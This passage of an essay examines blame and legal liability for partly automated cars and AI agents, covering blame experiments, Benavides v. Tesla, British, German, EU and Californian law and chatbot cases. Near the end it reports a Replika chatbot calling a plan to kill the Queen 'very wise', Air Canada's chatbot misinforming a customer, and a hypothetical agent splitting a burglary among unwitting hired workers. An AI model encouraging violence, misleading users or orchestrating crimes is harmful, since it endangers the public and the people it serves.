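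Daniel's car failed to track the most important reason to brake, which was that people might be in or near the lorry. Whether the car's actions trace back to the right person depends on what Daniel and the company knew. If Daniel thought the car could recognise any vehicle, he did not understand what he was supervising. An engineer at the company may have known about the weakness but had no part in running the system on the road. The car would then lack meaningful human control even though Daniel could have stopped it at any moment.

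This account explains why a company cannot create control just by putting a person in the driver's seat. But it is mainly a standard for designing and using machines, and a failure to meet it does not show who is at fault. If the company knew that drivers misunderstood the system and sold it anyway, the company deserves blame. If it had explained the weakness clearly and Daniel had ignored the explanation, much more of the blame would be his.

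### Is there a gap, and would it be bad?

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, because people hold one another responsible in several ways and can adapt these practices to new machines. After the crash, the mechanic's family can demand an explanation from the company and insist that it repair the software, so responsibility remains even if no engineer deserves punishment. Matthias could accept this and still say that nobody deserves blame for the software's mistake. They disagree partly about whether a "responsibility gap" means that no one is guilty or that no one has to answer for the harm in any way.

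Danaher has also argued that some gaps may be welcome when a choice is tragic, meaning that every option wrongs or harms someone and whoever decides must live with the result. Leaving such a choice to a machine could spare a person that burden. This argument doesn't apply to Daniel's case, because braking for the lorry would have harmed nobody. It would apply better if the car could have avoided the mechanic only by swerving into a motorcyclist. Even then, people would have chosen beforehand how the car should behave, so leaving the choice to the machine might hide their responsibility without removing it.

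### The moral crumple zone

Matthias fears that no one will bear the blame, but Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, fears that it will fall unfairly on the nearest person. She calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator takes the blame for a failure over which he or she had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

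Both can happen in the same case, because Matthias is concerned with what people deserve and Elish with how others treat them. If nobody clearly deserves blame for a death, people may still want someone to blame, and they can see the driver more easily than a team of engineers. After the fatal Tesla crash in 2016, rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of it. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator and declined to charge Uber.

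Daniel is only partly in a moral crumple zone, because he chose to read the message. But it would be unfair to treat his choice as the whole explanation. If the company knew that drivers of its cars often looked away for nine seconds, and it had a camera that could have warned them, it would also be at fault. Blaming the company would not mean blaming Daniel less, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. Two people who carelessly leave the same gate open can each deserve as much blame as one person who does it alone.

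### How people assign blame in experiments

Awad and Levine (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, report five experiments in which American participants read invented stories about a car that killed pedestrians. Most of the cars had a primary driver, who did the driving, and a secondary driver, whose job was to correct the primary driver's mistakes. Either could be a person or a machine.

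In some stories, only the secondary driver made a mistake, by swerving from a safe course into a pedestrian. In others, both drivers were at fault because the primary driver stayed on course towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Daniel's crash is the second kind, with the machine as the primary driver.

The first experiment had 786 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They rated on 100-point scales how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The table gives the combined averages from an earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018).

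| Primary driver | Secondary driver | Who made a mistake | Rating of the person | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Person | Person | 87 | 16 |
| Person | Machine | Machine | 19 | 84 |
| Machine | Person | Both | 73 | 57 |
| Person | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. When both did, they blamed the person more, mainly because they blamed a machine less if it shared the car with a person. Such a machine got a blame rating of 53 or 57, while two machines sharing a car each got about 68. Two people sharing a car each got about 74, close to the rating of a person who shared it with a machine. A company could benefit from the lower blame on its machine even if nobody blamed its customer any more harshly.

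The size of the effect varied greatly between the five experiments.

| Experiment | Participants in the analysis | How much higher people rated the person when both drivers erred |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Short stories | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2: Short stories, with ordinary and fully automated cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3: A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 389 | 3.6 points |
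| 4: Stories that looked like news articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5: The same news articles, shown to a nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

The fourth and fifth experiments had the same design, but their results differ by too much to be due to chance. The difference probably reflects who took part, since the first four experiments recruited participants through Mechanical Turk. The national result is the best guide to American opinion, and it shows a very small difference of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The third experiment's result also depended on the analysis. Awad and colleagues reported no significant effect in 2018, but the published version left out the ratings of programmers, used a simpler statistical model and found the small effect in the table.

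In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied a situation closer to Daniel's. In their study, 250 licensed drivers read about a partially automated car that suddenly signalled its driver to take over. The driver did not, and the car crashed. In different versions, the driver had been watching the road, looking for a podcast, reading the news, or thinking about dinner or a holiday.

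On 100-point scales, participants rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the car's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over, but they did not blame the driver less for that reason. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to do something else.

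Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because they think responsibility should match a person's ability to avoid the crash. That principle is too simple if it refers only to ability at the last moment. A drunk driver who can't brake in time still deserves blame because he chose to drink and drive. Daniel's choice to read counts against him in the same way. The criticism is more convincing for the driver whose mind wandered, since he may have made no such choice. Long periods of supervision also make anyone's mind more likely to wander.

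The study also asked how "responsible" each party was, a word that could mean several things. Some participants may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job, not that he deserved punishment.

### Why the results differ

The evidence is mixed on whether people blame robots more than humans for the same decisions. A 2018 version of a paper by Awad and colleagues cited work by Malle and colleagues suggesting that they may, but the published version instead cites a study by Li and colleagues, including Malle, that suggests the opposite. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes an experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failure more than a machine-like one. In another experiment, people gave a robot more blame or credit if it behaved autonomously, even when this behaviour did not directly contribute to the task.

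The results are easier to reconcile if people blame whoever seems to have had the power to prevent the harm. A driver with a steering wheel seems to have that power. Beckers and colleagues cite research in which people shifted blame to the car or its maker when the driver had no way to override the machine. A robot that looks human or acts by itself may also seem more able to have acted differently. However, the experiments also differ in their tasks, questions and participants, and these differences could explain the results too. Researchers could test the role of perceived power by describing the same crash to everyone and changing only whether the driver has a brake pedal and how independent the car seems.

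The 2026 experiments on AI teammates also had mixed results. In the bank-loan study, people took slightly more responsibility when working with an AI than with a person, but a small subgroup of the managers studied by Wiles and colleagues shifted some accountability to an "AI employee". A label that makes software seem more independent may therefore weaken the tendency to hold the nearest person responsible.

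Unfair blame is hard to separate from real fault in news reports of crashes. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7 percent of reported crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8 percent of those involving other vehicles. Automation may make drivers less attentive, or police and journalists may look harder for distraction when a car was partly driving itself. The reports are not enough to tell whether one or both explanations are right.

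### Blame in the three framings

If the car is a tool, only people can be to blame for the mechanic's death. Under the rule for candles, Daniel is responsible if the car worked as its manual described, and the company is responsible if it didn't. But the company wrote the manual. If a warning that the car "may fail to detect any vehicle" were enough to make every failure the driver's fault, the company could avoid blame by including that warning. Anyone who treats the car as a tool therefore has to ask both whether Daniel used it properly and whether the company gave him a tool that an ordinary person could supervise.

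If the car is a working partner, it failed Daniel by not warning him that it could not handle the lorry, and he failed it by not watching. Daniel can apologise and change how he drives because he understands what he did wrong. The company can update the car, but the car cannot understand or respond to criticism, so the company has to answer for the car's part. Even a future car with moral standing would need to understand and respond to reasons before it could deserve blame.

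The successor framing fits the crash only if people have given up much more control. Suppose that AI systems design the cars, decide how much risk is acceptable and do not let anyone overrule them. Daniel is a passenger with no brake pedal, and no engineer could have changed the software. Matthias's responsibility gap would then be real unless the AI systems could deserve blame. People who had knowingly handed over that control might still be to blame for doing so, but a passenger born a century later would not.

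## Who answers in law for cars and software agents

After Daniel's crash, the mechanic's family may need money long before anyone settles who deserves the blame. They could sue Daniel for negligence, but they would have to show that he drove less carefully than a reasonable person would have and that this caused the death. They could also bring a product liability claim against the carmaker, where they would have to show that the car's design or warnings were defective. If that liability is strict, they do not have to show that anyone at the company was careless.

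Under the third route, an insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that a 2018 British law confirmed this role for insurers in accidents involving automated vehicles. The law covers only cars that are driving themselves, so it would not apply to Daniel's Level 2 car.

Negligence and product liability both treat the car as a tool, because negligence requires a careless user and product liability requires a defective product. If a court divides the loss between driver and maker, the result resembles a partnership between driver and car, but the company pays the car's share. Insurance fits either view, since insurers pay the victim before anyone decides who was driving badly. None of these routes would work if AI ruled, because each depends on a court being able to force a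 person or company to pay.

### The crash in Key Largo

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him.

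The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out facts that the two sides mostly accepted. Autopilot, a Level 2 system, limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound an alert or brake. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

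McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had been looking. At his speed, that gave him about 11 seconds. He accepted that driving safely was his job, though he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla had some warning that he supervised Autopilot poorly. In three months of ownership, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Its manual said that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a two-lane county road.

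According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the plaintiffs said the car was defective because it lacked three things:

- geofencing, which would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

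Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019. This is a good answer to the complaint about braking but a weaker one to the complaint about geofencing, because the software already applied a lower speed limit away from highways and so could apparently tell what kind of road it was on.

Tesla's better argument is about causation. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that his phone might have distracted him even in a car without Autopilot. To blame the missing geofence, the jury had to infer that he would have looked up sooner if the car had not been steering for him. Research on automation complacency makes that plausible, but nobody can prove it was true of McGee.

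### How 33 percent became $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's share of these compensatory damages was $42.6 million. Of this, $19.5 million was for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

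McGee's share would have been about $86.4 million, but the judgment does not require anyone to pay it. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that he had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, not to compensate a victim. Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, more than four-fifths of it punitive, for a crash for which the jury held it one-third responsible.

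Both sides agree that Florida law limits punitive damages but disagree on how the limit applies here. Tesla says the maximum is three times its own share of the compensatory damages. Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the plaintiffs read a pre-trial agreement as allowing a multiple of all the compensatory damages, which would put the award well within the limit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of Tesla's share. The table shows what each result would cost Tesla if the compensatory award stayed the same.

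| If the appeal court decides that | Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| The jury's award stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| The maximum is three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| The maximum is equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Tesla deserves no punishment | None | $42.6 million |
| Tesla is not liable at all | None | Nothing |

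The punitive award is the part most open to attack. For punitive damages, Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence comparable to manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation points out that the plaintiffs tried the case only on strict liability, which requires no fault, and that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages in 2025 on facts the foundation considers similar. The plaintiffs' strongest reply is that Tesla knew drivers misused the system. Tesla says it responded with warnings, studies and improvements, so the dispute is partly about how much a company must do once it knows drivers are misusing its system.

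Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal court for the Eleventh Circuit. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia sided with Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

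The Chamber of Commerce calls verdicts like this an "innovation tax" that will lead companies to abandon life-saving features. It notes that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane might also brake for hazards that are not there and cause a crash behind it. Uber's engineers had the same worry when they added the one-second delay in Tempe. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have money at stake. The insurers' research gives the Chamber some support on automatic braking, which seems to prevent crashes, but much less on automated steering, for which IIHS found little evidence of a safety benefit.

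### Britain's driver who isn't driving

In Florida the law treated McGee as the driver throughout. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a different role for people in cars that pass a "self-driving test". To pass, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without needing someone to watch it and be ready to step in at once. While such a car drives itself, a person in it who could take the controls is a "user-in-charge". With some exceptions, she is not criminally liable for how the car drives.

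The immunity can continue after she takes over. Suppose the car drifts towards a cyclist, and she grabs the wheel just before they collide. She is protected if the car's earlier driving caused the offence, unless her own driving also contributed to it and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. Without this rule, she might be legally safer leaving the wheel alone.

PACTS's road safety briefing *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024) lists the duties that the user-in-charge still has: roadworthiness, maintenance and taking control when the car issues a timed "transition demand". An authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer, is responsible for how the car drives. If a car can make the whole journey by itself and has no user-in-charge, an operator oversees everything except the driving. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving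 Vehicles In Great Britain* likens the arrangement with a user-in-charge to Level 3 automation and the one without to Levels 4 and 5.

This removes much of the risk that the person in the seat becomes a moral crumple zone. But while a person who drives through a red light commits an offence, a company whose car does the same may face regulatory sanctions instead. That could be the better remedy, because a regulator can make the company repair every car, but it may not satisfy a family that wants somebody convicted.

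The Act would not have helped McGee, whose car was only Level 2. For cars that do qualify, the Act requires the government to aim for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, as Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* explains. That is a higher standard than the benchmarks in the comparisons that favour Waymo, which include drunk and distracted drivers.

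Most of this has not yet taken effect. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but many of its provisions were not yet in force in January 2026. On 23 April 2026 the government laid regulations for permits to carry passengers, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). The government has also opened a pilot scheme for cars with no human driver. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for bringing the whole Act into effect.

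Insurers are still waiting for some of the details. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says they need data from the car to establish whether the person or the system was in control. The Florida case shows why, because after years of litigation Tesla and the plaintiffs still disagreed about whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking.

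### Germany, California and the European Union

Since 2021 German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. This person can switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre, such as driving around an obstruction, but does not have to watch it constantly. The law thus avoids asking a person to watch for a rare failure, a task people do badly. A victim can claim from the vehicle's keeper without proving that anyone was careless.

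Police officers in California give traffic tickets to drivers, so they had no one to ticket when a driverless car broke the rules. Under a law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can instead issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice's effect depends on what the department does with it, because the notice itself is not a fine.

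The European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, and the maker can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update. If a case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, a court can presume one, provided that a defect is at least likely.

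The directive would divide liability differently in a case like Benavides. A maker's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the harm. If a European court found such a car defective, the victims could claim full compensation from the maker, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The maker would bear the risk that the driver could not pay, a risk the victims bore in Florida.

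Ning and Ding object that product rules rest on a clear chain of control from manufacturer to product, and that this chain weakens as a system learns and adapts. Under the directive, courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, which partly meets the objection. The directive helps less when the product works as designed and a customer uses it badly. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims against users of AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims therefore still depend on national law.

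The new directive would not help the company whose software agent paid a forged invoice. It compensates only people, and it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss. The company would have to rely on its contract with the agent's developer, and that contract may limit what the developer owes.

### When a chatbot or an agent causes the loss

A 2024 Canadian case is the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its chatbot says. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, and the airline refused to pay it. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the airline was responsible for everything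 on its website, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The ruling treats the chatbot as a tool and the company as its user. It comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts. The case was also simple, because the chatbot gave false information on the airline's own site and only one company was involved. An agent that books hotels through other companies' agents would involve more parties, who could blame one another for errors.

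California has barred part of Air Canada's argument by statute. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Matthias's responsibility gap may therefore still arise when courts decide what a company could have foreseen.

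Another approach is to put legal duties on the agent itself. Ning and Ding cite a proposal for "law-following AI", under which sufficiently capable agents would have duties whether or not they were legal persons. The simplest way to apply this is as a design standard. An agent told to raise a firm's profits would have to refuse to fix prices, and a developer that sold an agent without this restraint would be liable, so no one would need to punish the agent. But laws are often vague or disputed, and an agent that refused every doubtful instruction would be much less useful than a lawyer who could explain the risk.

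### Agents that hire people

These rules assume that somebody can trace the harm to a company or a user. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers a harder case, in which an agent hires people through an online labour platform. One such platform, RentAHuman, lets agents advertise physical tasks. In February 2026 an agent used it to ask for someone to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook notes that some users call the site a scam, so the example is better evidence that such hiring is technically possible than that it is common.

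A software agent could divide a burglary into errands for people who don't know the plan: one photographs a back door, another collects a parcel of tools and a third hires a van. Under the principle of innocent agency, someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is generally not guilty of it, and liability falls instead on the person who used them. Here the software used them, but it has no guilty mind in law. Its user might not have intended a burglary either, if he had asked only for a profitable business plan.

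The law on encouraging a crime has the same difficulty. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal palace with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. When he told his Replika chatbot his plan, it replied that this was "very wise". The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not decide whether Replika's maker was liable. A human friend who had meant to encourage him could have been convicted, because English courts count even very slight encouragement.

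Krook would hold users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and would make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Krook also considers punishing the AI itself but finds it impractical.

Strict liability is easier to justify for the user than for the workers. The user chose to give an agent a credit card and an open-ended goal, and can set a spending limit or check its messages. A courier who earns a few pounds for moving a parcel sees almost none of the plan. Making her criminally liable regardless of what she knew would turn her into another moral crumple zone. The platform is better placed to help because it could refuse jobs from any agent without an identified person or company behind it. A rule requiring this would also deal with Krook's case of an anonymous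 user, at least on platforms that obeyed it.

### Can the rules for cars carry over?

Cars are unusually easy to regulate because they have number plates, registered keepers and compulsory insurance, and a crash leaves evidence on the road. A software agent may have none of these. Its user can run a copy on a private computer, and it can act in several countries within a minute. The victim may never learn that an agent was involved, and a rule that makes the provider pay is little help to a victim who cannot find the provider.

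Some parts of the car rules could still work for software agents. A bank's agents already need permission to move money, so a regulator could require the bank to register each agent, keep records of its actions and insure against its mistakes. The insurer would pay a customer whose savings had gone to a fraudster, then recover the money from the bank or the developer. The customer would not have to prove which of the two was at fault.

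The user-in-charge is harder to copy for software agents. Britain can relieve this person of responsibility because an authorised company answers for a defined activity, driving, under conditions the regulator has examined. A provider could make a similar promise about an agent that only files tax returns, but could not sensibly make it about an agent that accepts any instruction, since nobody would know what to test. Providers that want customers to stop checking an agent's work could first accept liability for that work, task by task, and customers should keep checking if their provider refuses.
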